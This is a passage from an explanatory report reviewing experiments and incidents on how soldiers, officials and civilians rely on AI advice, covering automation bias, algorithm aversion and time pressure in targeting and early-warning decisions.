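The time people take and the information they look up can also indicate whether they checked the advice. In Agarwal and colleagues' second stage, people who saw the AI's assessment spent an average of 44.6 seconds on a statement and clicked on the search link 37 per cent of the time, compared with 48.3 seconds and 42 per cent for those who didn't see it. The drop in effort was largest when the AI was confident.

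The researchers estimated that checking less had almost no effect on the overall quality of people's own information, though it lowered that quality somewhat when the AI was confident that a statement was false. A fast decision is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. In a wargame, recording whether a team opened the raw radar data before acting on a warning would be more informative, particularly when that data contradicted the AI.

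AI advice can change a team's confidence without changing its decision. Suppose a hesitant team already plans to strike and the AI agrees. The decision stays the same, and Schemmer and colleagues' rates exclude the case, but the team may become more certain and stop looking for alternatives. Recording confidence before and after the advice would detect the increase in certainty.

Asking people how much they trust the AI is easy, but it is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed it more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Rahman and colleagues found that tailored arguments changed people's rankings but had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or correct they considered the AI. Participants did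 report feeling more influenced, so asking about influence may be more useful than asking about trust. Schemmer and colleagues also found that explanations made people accept more correct advice while their trust ratings stayed about the same.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and the two can differ for good reasons. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) treats self-confidence as a separate influence, since people who are sure of their own answer may ignore advice from a source they respect. An officer may therefore override an AI for reasons other than algorithm aversion.

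### Better advisers move the benchmark

The right amount of reliance depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person using it. The warning system described earlier detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives false alarms 10 per cent of the time. With a prior of 1 per cent, a commander who treats its warning as a 50 per cent chance of attack is overreacting, because the true figure is about 8 per cent. The same response would be correct if a new version detected 99 per cent of attacks and gave false alarms only 1 per cent of the time, because the chance of attack after a warning would then be exactly 50 per cent.

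Agarwal and colleagues estimated how a better AI would change the results of their fact-checking task. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it access to the web. They assumed that people would respond to any given probability as they had before, instead of running the experiment again.

| AI fact-checker | Always following the AI | People deciding with its advice | Share of cases best left to people |
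|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% correct | 74.1% correct | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web access | 86.4% correct | 83.0% correct | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who saw the AI's advice were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, because their overrides added useful knowledge. If people overrode the newer model in the same way, they would be less accurate than the AI, because they would more often replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Researchers therefore can't judge people who use a newer system by the override rate that suited an older one.

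An AI adviser's accuracy on familiar cases may not carry over to a crisis unlike anything in its training data, so the benchmark should reflect the adviser's performance on the decisions in the game. Better advisers also make over-reliance harder to measure because they give people fewer mistakes to catch. An adviser that is right 99 per cent of the time would give wrong advice in only about ten of 1,000 games. Researchers can add errors, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but players who notice them will have good reason to trust the adviser less.

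## How do soldiers and officials use AI advice in controlled experiments?

Several research teams have tested how soldiers, officials and civilians respond to AI in simulated security tasks. In some experiments, people gave up correct answers because the AI gave a different one. In others, they ignored the AI or preferred a human's advice. The tasks ranged from identifying an aircraft in a few seconds to deciding whether to approve a strike.

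### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest experiment is Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

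An adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether its answer was right, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, switching varied with people's AI background. This was an index of their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle of the scale, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

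Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most rely on it about as much as they should. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

A switch can correct a mistake or create one, so the switching rates alone don't establish this. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the switches on AI advice led to the right answer, roughly what they would achieve by switching blindly. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent did. However, few participants had that much background. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both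 factual questions about AI correctly.

Switching also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice round right switched their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with just over 25 per cent for those who got none right. The average participant got 2.65 out of five, hardly better than guessing. The experiment therefore mostly shows how people use advice when they have little idea of the answer, and a trained radar operator may not be in that position.

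### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. They are considerably uncertain, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public).

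The real difference between the public and the cadets may be larger. Wrong advice can only turn a right answer into a wrong one if the person was initially right, and the public probably had fewer right answers initially, since they got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed far more algorithm aversion than automation bias. By their count, the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. This finding is doubtful because of how they seem to have counted. The cadets' figure is 229 out of 516 rounds. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice in total:

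236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The 516 rounds therefore seem to include those in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, the cadets "rejected" correct advice almost 90 per cent of the time. But many of these cadets had probably identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch. The study is better evidence of how often people accept bad advice than of how often they refuse good advice.

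The cadets also paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, without explaining why, but the cadets switch less on either count.)

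Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was sensible given what the researchers had told them. But the researchers had decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so an adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as one described as untested. Officers who pay attention to test records will make better decisions only if those records predict how the system performs in the field.

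Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training is a likely cause of the difference, but say they can't prove it. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the public sample in other ways. They were all American and 72 per cent male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male. The cadets took part three years later, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. When asked after the task, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while far more of the public agreed than disagreed.

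### Approving strikes with a replica targeting system

Identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile is a question of fact, but approving a strike also involves weighing the target's importance against the likely harm to civilians. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, studied strike decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a military AI targeting system for the experiments.

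The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to give participants intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts and test which source they deferred to more. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human analysts. The gap was especially clear when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians or civilian property.

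Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information "eliminated the gap".

The experiment is the best evidence so far that soldiers don't automatically defer to AI when lives are at stake, because its participants were military personnel and its software resembled a real system. But comparing an AI with a human analyst can only show which one people defer to more. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of the strikes that a human analyst recommends and 80 per cent of those that an AI recommends, without checking any of them. The comparison would show aversion to the AI but not the officers' failure to check either source's advice.

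This is one reason the result doesn't settle the dispute over how carefully Israeli officers checked Lavender's targets. Study participants also know that researchers will look at their answers, and they don't have a commander demanding more targets.

A lower approval rate for AI recommendations is not necessarily a mistake. Officers have good reason to be more cautious with an AI if it is less reliable than the analysts, or if it can't provide reasons for its recommendations when civilians are at risk. Researchers would need to show that the AI gave better advice than the analysts before calling this caution algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Raising the approval rate to match that for analysts is an improvement only if the additional approvals are for strikes that officers should approve.

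### AI labels in a shooting task

An Australian team tested a simpler form of AI advice, the labels that computer-vision software puts on objects in a video. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the experiment.

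Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Shooting was correct only if the stranger was armed. The labels were correct in about a third of the clips, wrong in another third, and absent from the rest.

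The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels had no detectable effect on how often they decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they made the video darker and blurrier for another 27 cadets. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

| Label | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
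|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The researchers present these figures as results for the rifle-and-camera series, but they match the totals for both series combined.)

The researchers suggest that the cadets ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. If so, their trust was often misplaced. The researchers' model estimates that, with clear video and a wrong label, cadets would decide correctly 94 per cent of the time when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when the stranger held a camera, meaning they would shoot about two-thirds of the strangers with cameras. The camera's unusual shape probably made it look like a weapon. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors, but they had almost no benefit in the model. The cadets also remained highly confident when they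 were wrong, and were more confident with blurred video than with clear video.

The study also says that cadets hesitated to shoot, citing a figure of 96.1 per cent for how often they were right when they should have held fire. That contradicts the results for the camera. The figure seems instead to be the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, in which case the data suggest that cadets were too quick to shoot.

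The cadets might have ignored the labels because about half were wrong, which made them no more useful than a coin toss. It was therefore appropriate for cadets not to rely on them. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that the researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong. Many cadets said that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use an AI that is right about 80 per cent of the time.

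### What a null result from 81 people can rule out

Failing to detect an effect is different from showing that there isn't one. The most useful comparison is between correct and wrong labels, because cadets who followed the labels would do better with the first and worse with the second. Across both groups, the cadets decided correctly in about 75.6 per cent of clips with correct labels and 74.7 per cent of those with wrong ones, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. With roughly 325 decisions of each kind, the standard error of the difference is:

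√(0.756 × 0.244 / 325 + 0.747 × 0.253 / 325) ≈ 0.034

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly −6 to +8 percentage points. This calculation treats every decision as independent, although each cadet made twelve. Correct labels are therefore unlikely to have improved decisions by 10 points or more compared with wrong ones, but the experiment can't rule out an improvement of 5 points.

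For the blurred video alone, the interval is much wider, from about −15 to +9 points. The model estimates that, for a rifle in the blurred clips, replacing a wrong label with no label would lower the chance of a correct decision from 87 to 70 per cent. Wrong labels would be unlikely to help that much, and the estimate is not statistically significant. But a study that can't distinguish a 17-point difference from chance can't show that labels don't matter in poor visibility, where soldiers would need them most.

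To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference, researchers would need about 1,200 decisions with each type of label, or nearly 300 cadets making four decisions of each type. The result would still apply only to an AI that performs as badly as this one did.

### A robot that disagrees at random

The strongest evidence of excessive reliance comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024). Civilian participants briefly saw a series of images marked as friend or enemy. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it was friend or enemy and decide whether to fire. They could change their minds after a robot gave its opinion.

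The robot's opinions were random, but participants usually reversed their decisions when it disagreed with them. They became less confident and considerably less accurate as a result. Making the robot more humanlike increased their trust only modestly. Participants who considered it intelligent were more easily swayed.

These participants had much less information than the Australian cadets. They couldn't look at the marked image again, so disagreement from the AI gave them reason to doubt their memory. That doubt is reasonable if the adviser is competent, and they had no quick way to discover that its advice was random. The experiment shows that useless advice can change many decisions about killing, but it doesn't show that people would defer as readily if they could check the evidence. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred to a person just as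 often.

### When officials face an AI attacker

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University has studied how national security professionals behave when AI is involved in a crisis. In Whyte's best-described experiment, the AI was on the attacking side, though people sometimes cite this work as evidence about AI advice.

According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, nearly 700 homeland security or emergency management workers from the United States and three European countries took part in a simulation. In the scenario, a foreign government was interfering in an election in their country. Whyte assigned participants to face human hackers, hackers with some help from AI, or an attack run entirely by an AI.

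Those facing the AI-run attack were more hesitant, doubted their training more and asked for more intelligence. Experience and education affected how people handled the AI-assisted attack, but not the AI-run one. A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession instead took risks that went against their training. Whyte couldn't assign beliefs at random, so other traits might explain this group's recklessness.

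The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025), Whyte's article on emergency managers, also reports that people became less assertive when they saw AI shaping events, but not when AI was absent or only gave limited help to human analysts.

Another article by Whyte deals more directly with advice. According to a VCU Wilder School summary, it used two large simulations to compare crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, and with AI that could make decisions itself. Participants hesitated and asked for more information when the AI was in charge, but behaved much as usual when it was only an aid. This suggests that people respond to how much authority an AI has, as well as to its presence. The hesitation doesn't show how much participants relied on the AI, because an official who asks for more information may still follow its recommendation.

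### Why do the results differ?

| Study | Participants | Decision | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Is the aircraft friendly or hostile? | AI or human adviser, stated testing, right or wrong advice | Switching on AI advice peaked at 25% among people with moderate AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Same | Same | Cadets switched to wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, the public 18.2% |
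| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve a strike? | AI or human intelligence, collateral damage, explanations | Less approval with AI, especially when collateral damage was high |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Shoot or hold fire? | Correct, wrong or no AI label | No detectable effect |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Friend or enemy, from memory? | Whether a robot agreed, and how humanlike it was | Most decisions reversed when the robot disagreed |
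| Whyte, as described by VCU Wilder School | Almost 700 security professionals | How to respond to election interference? | Human, AI-assisted or AI-run attack | More hesitation when an AI ran the attack |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues found that people deferred to a machine, while *Black Box Warfare* found that they preferred a human source. Both could be true of the same person, who might trust a human officer more than an AI but still drop their own judgement when either one disagreed. The studies with a human adviser also differ from one another. In the nine-country survey, people switched most often for a human analyst when the adviser had been extensively tested, but were more willing to switch for an AI when it was still in testing. So a preference for humans or machines can depend on how researchers describe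 them.

The adviser's stated accuracy does not seem to explain the larger differences. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. This description had more effect on people with above-average trust in AI and hardly any on the rest. It had a larger effect on the West Point cadets, though they still switched less than the public. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College found that military personnel's trust in AI for strategic deliberations depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. However, that experiment measured attitudes. The Australian cadets' loss of trust suggests that people may care more about the mistakes they see than about what researchers tell them.

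Training fits the overall pattern better. The three studies of soldiers and cadets found resistance to AI advice or relatively little reliance on it, while civilians changed their answers more often in the aircraft task and deferred to a robot that gave random advice. But the studies of soldiers also used different tasks, so the pattern could have other causes. Only Kahn and colleagues gave both groups the same task, and they couldn't separate the effect of training from differences in who chooses a military career. To test training directly, researchers would need to train a random half of a group of officers, then give all of them the same AI adviser.

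Higher stakes probably make people more wary of AI, at least when they have to approve a strike. *Black Box Warfare* provides the best evidence, because the gap between AI and human sources was larger when more civilians were at risk. But high stakes don't always produce resistance, since the people who deferred to Holbrook's robot were also deciding whether to kill. The deaths in all these experiments were imaginary, and real ones might make an officer either more careful or more eager to share responsibility with a machine.

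The most convincing explanation for the robot's large effect is that people couldn't check the evidence. They had only a fading memory of it, while the Australian cadets had a video in front of them. In the nine-country survey, people were 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch on AI advice in the harder rounds, when more of the aircraft was hidden. But those rounds also came last and could give people less time, so the increase might be due to time pressure instead of poor visibility. Seeing the evidence also only protects people from bad advice if they interpret it correctly, and the cadets who shot people carrying cameras did not.

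## What does time pressure do to reliance on AI advice?

A US president warned of incoming nuclear missiles might have 15 minutes to respond, and the crew of an air-defence battery might have seconds. Some experiments support the common expectation that such time pressure makes decision-makers rely more on AI advice, but in others people followed advice less when they had less time to consider it.

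### Why haste could push either way

Hurried people may rely more on AI advice because accepting a recommendation is quicker than checking it. Anchoring could strengthen this tendency. People often start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it as they think. If they see the AI's answer first and have to stop early, they will end up closer to it.

But advice also takes time to consider. Someone who has already formed a view has to read the recommendation, compare it with their own answer and decide whether to switch, so keeping the first answer is easier when time is running out.

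Both effects fit the drift diffusion model, a standard model of quick choices. It treats a decision between two answers as a point moving between two boundaries, one for each answer. Evidence pulls the point towards one answer, random noise moves it back and forth, and the person decides when it reaches a boundary. People in a hurry settle for less evidence, so their boundaries are closer together. Advice can make the point start closer to the recommended answer.

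Let A be the distance from the midpoint to each boundary, s the head start, and v the strength of the evidence for the recommended answer (negative if the evidence is against it). With the noise set to a standard size, the probability of choosing the recommended answer is:

P = (1 − e^(−2v(A + s))) / (1 − e^(−4vA))

Suppose the advice is wrong and v is −1. For an unhurried person with A = 1, a head start of 0.3 raises the probability of the wrong answer by 11 percentage points, from 12 to 23 per cent. For a hurried person with A = 0.5, the same head start raises it by 35 points, from 27 to 62 per cent. But if someone is too hurried to read the advice, they get no head start and the advice has no effect.

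Time pressure also changes what people do without advice. In the invented warship game, the AI adviser raised the share of teams that fired from 40 to 70 per cent. Suppose that with a much shorter deadline, the figures were 60 and 80 per cent. Agreement with the AI would have risen from 70 to 80 per cent, but reliance would have fallen from 30 percentage points to 20. In general:

change in reliance = (S₁ − S₀) − (L₁ − L₀)

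S is the share of teams that act under a short deadline, and L is the share that act under a long one. 1 marks teams with an adviser and 0 marks teams without one. Researchers need all four groups to calculate the change.

### Experiments that varied the time

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules. One medicine was best, another was acceptable, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, the acceptable one about 20 per cent, and a wrong one about 20 per cent.

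Everyone worked for 20 minutes, but only a randomly chosen half saw timers. One timer counted down the session and the other suggested spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some had no AI, and another group got a mixture. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the person's answer.

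| AI advice | Average score, no timers | Average score, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, the rise was 8 points. The 10-point difference between these increases has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance and is only weak evidence that answering first protects people from the effects of haste.

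The 18 points may also overstate the change in reliance, because the measure counts any agreement with the AI, whether or not the advice caused it. A second-best medicine is a valid answer, and hurried people might have settled for it without any advice. People without an AI scored 15 points lower when they saw timers, so haste led to more poor choices even without AI advice.

Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been sensible. Advice shown with the puzzle improved scores by 11 points without timers and by 23 points with them. The AI alone would have scored about 70 per cent, far more than people under time pressure scored without it. But the groups without an AI were small, so the apparent doubling of its benefit could be due to chance.

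In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues had each person alternate between timed and untimed shifts. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle rose from 51 to 56 per cent in the timed shifts, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is probably because people who had worked a timed shift kept up the same pace after the timers disappeared. Researchers who give the same players an urgent crisis and then a slow one could therefore miss an effect of time pressure.

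The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is shortened. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to study a problem before giving a first answer and how long they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. The problems involved spatial reasoning and estimating numbers of objects. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of having longer to study the problem depended on the task.

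The timing of the advice could explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. When the AI's answer appeared with the alien puzzle, following it saved time. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, people already had an answer, so switching took extra work. A commander who receives a recommendation before looking at the evidence may therefore respond to time pressure differently from one who has already chosen a plan.

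### Experts with ten seconds

Most of these participants were ordinary internet users solving unfamiliar puzzles. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 trained pathology staff, most with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

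The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. But because the formula uses absolute distances, it also counts movement away from the AI's estimate as reliance. If a pathologist estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and then changes to 20, the formula gives 0.33, although the weight of advice would be −1. Time pressure could therefore raise the score by making estimates more erratic, even if nobody paid more attention to the AI. No comparison group made a second estimate without AI, so the study can't show whether the increase came from more attention to the AI or from more erratic estimates.

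Time pressure did not make the experts accept wrong advice more often. The researchers counted how often an expert correctly judged whether a sample contained at least 25 per cent cancerous cells, then reversed that judgement after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 decisions (about 7 per cent) in each condition, with and without time pressure.

In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Across all the images, the AI made the experts more accurate, with or without the countdown.

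Reviews of earlier work also differ, even about the same experiment. Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where haste reduced reliance. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, 2025) emphasise that participants accepted many wrong recommendations. Both could be right, since people could rely on advice less when rushed and still accept many wrong recommendations.

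*Offloading Score* (2026), by contrast, assumes that time pressure increases reliance. It proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI, and tests the measure by checking whether people given one hour for a coding task score higher than people given four. If time pressure sometimes lowers reliance, a good measure could fail this test.

### Soldiers under a four-second deadline

Salatino and colleagues provide the most direct military evidence. They asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without AI support. In the hardest scenarios, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops.

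The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI. They report only one significant effect on the rate of attack, that of the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 60 per cent of the dilemmas, and 2 per cent of the cases where they should have held back.

Participants may still have taken the AI's advice into account. The researchers compared attack rates with and without the AI, but did not report how often people followed each recommendation. If the AI made people more willing to attack in some cases and less willing in others, the effects could cancel out.

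Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI support. Their average rating fell from 75 to 69 on a scale from −100 to 100. It also fell from 73 to 71 under the shorter deadline. Salatino and colleagues connect this to over-reliance, but people can feel less responsible without changing what they decide.

*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis (van Rossum, 2025), compared an AI with a human adviser, which none of the studies above did. Its 74 participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. When people had enough time, they tended to go against the less accurate AI. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not make people rely more on the more accurate AI. It did make them agree more with the more accurate human.

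van Rossum used the drift diffusion model to analyse the choices, and found that advice mainly changed people's starting point. That supports the head-start explanation, at least for quick visual judgements. Another student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, found no significant effect of the time limit or the type of adviser on decisions involving social risk. But participants always faced the time limit in the second half, so practice could have hidden an effect.

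### A false nuclear alarm

An undergraduate thesis tested AI advice in a situation like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The 113 participants faced five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons, and decide whether to strike first.

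The researcher assigned participants to three groups. The control group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear security data, but the researcher controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The "robust" AI gave sensible assessments in all four, while the "brittle" AI gave an absurdly high risk for one of the safer crises.

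In the fifth crisis, the indicators gave little cause for alarm, but both AIs put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Of the 113 participants, 11 of the 35 with the robust AI struck (31.4 per cent), compared with 3 of the 34 in the control group (8.8 per cent) and 4 of the 44 with the brittle AI (9.1 per cent).

The robust AI's advice therefore raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points. If the advice had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 41 points.

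Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an enemy attack above about 61 per cent. The AI's estimate was 67 per cent, so anyone who adopted it would have passed that threshold. An estimate of 50 per cent might have led to far fewer launches, even if people trusted the AI just as much.

The experiment can't show whether the 105-second limit contributed to these launches, because everyone had the same limit. It measured the effect of advice under a short deadline (S₁ − S₀), but not the effect with plenty of time (L₁ − L₀). Even if participants spent all their time reading, they had only about four seconds per indicator, so they may have turned to the AI because they couldn't read everything. But they might have followed it even with an hour to decide, since it had been reliable four times.

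There was also no human adviser for comparison, so an intelligence officer with the same record might have persuaded just as many people to launch.

The researcher suggests that showing operators a serious AI failure during training could protect them from automation bias. The low launch rate with the brittle AI supports this, but the final test was another false alarm of the same kind, so it couldn't show whether the earlier failure would also make people dismiss a real warning. Participants had good reason to trust the brittle AI less after seeing it fail once in four crises, and their response may have been ordinary learning about its accuracy.

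The participants were also not people who would make such a decision. Their average age was 27, and 68 per cent reported no relevant expertise. Real leaders might be more careful, but they might also have used their system successfully for years and face far more data than anyone could check.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two military disasters suggest that urgent decisions can go wrong in opposite ways. When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship was already fighting Iranian vessels. Its crew had been warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending and fired, killing nearly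 300 people.

In a later paper, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat this as algorithm aversion, but the 2024 account says only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". Failing to notice information on a crowded display is different from seeing it and deciding that the computer is wrong.

Other accounts disagree about what the system did. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdown to support a theory that flaws in acquiring and developing military software cause accidents. Because experts are so divided, the Vincennes shootdown is weak evidence that stress makes people reject AI advice.

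The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a better-supported example of too much trust. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system wrongly classified a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 as threats and shot them down, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports that these were two of only 11 Patriot launches, and that the F-18 was lost after the Army had introduced new measures to keep humans in control.

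Time pressure was part of the problem when Patriot crews engaged mistaken targets. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default and warned that operators would have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. But training also relied on repetitive drills, and Patriot had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. In some of the incidents, a person confirmed the mistaken target before the system fired.

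The crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked information. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a British inquiry that found the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew had only a limited picture of the airspace, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed. Extra time might not have helped much if the crew had no other source to check.

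Aegis and Patriot can perform very similar functions, but the Navy trained its crews to rely on human judgement, while the Army trained its crews to rely on the machine. That difference is a plausible reason for the opposite errors, although two disasters with different crews, targets and equipment can't establish that it caused them.

### Deadlines, stress and overload

"Time pressure" often covers three separate problems. A short deadline limits how long people can think. Stress comes from danger, responsibility or fear, and can persist when there is plenty of time. Information overload means having more to read or hear than anyone can process before deciding. The pathologists had a short deadline but only one image to examine. Timers made the people treating aliens feel hurried, though they could take longer than the suggested 60 seconds. The nuclear-warning experiment combined a short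 deadline with overload, using 25 indicators and a 105-second limit.

The three could affect reliance differently. Overload gives people a strong reason to follow an AI that can process all the information, because they can't check it all themselves. Fear might instead draw their attention to signs of attack, making them accept an AI's warning but reject its reassurance. No experiment described here tested that possibility.

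Raising the stakes doesn't necessarily make people more careful with advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. Higher stakes reduced the extra confidence people gained from the advice but did not significantly change the loss in accuracy.

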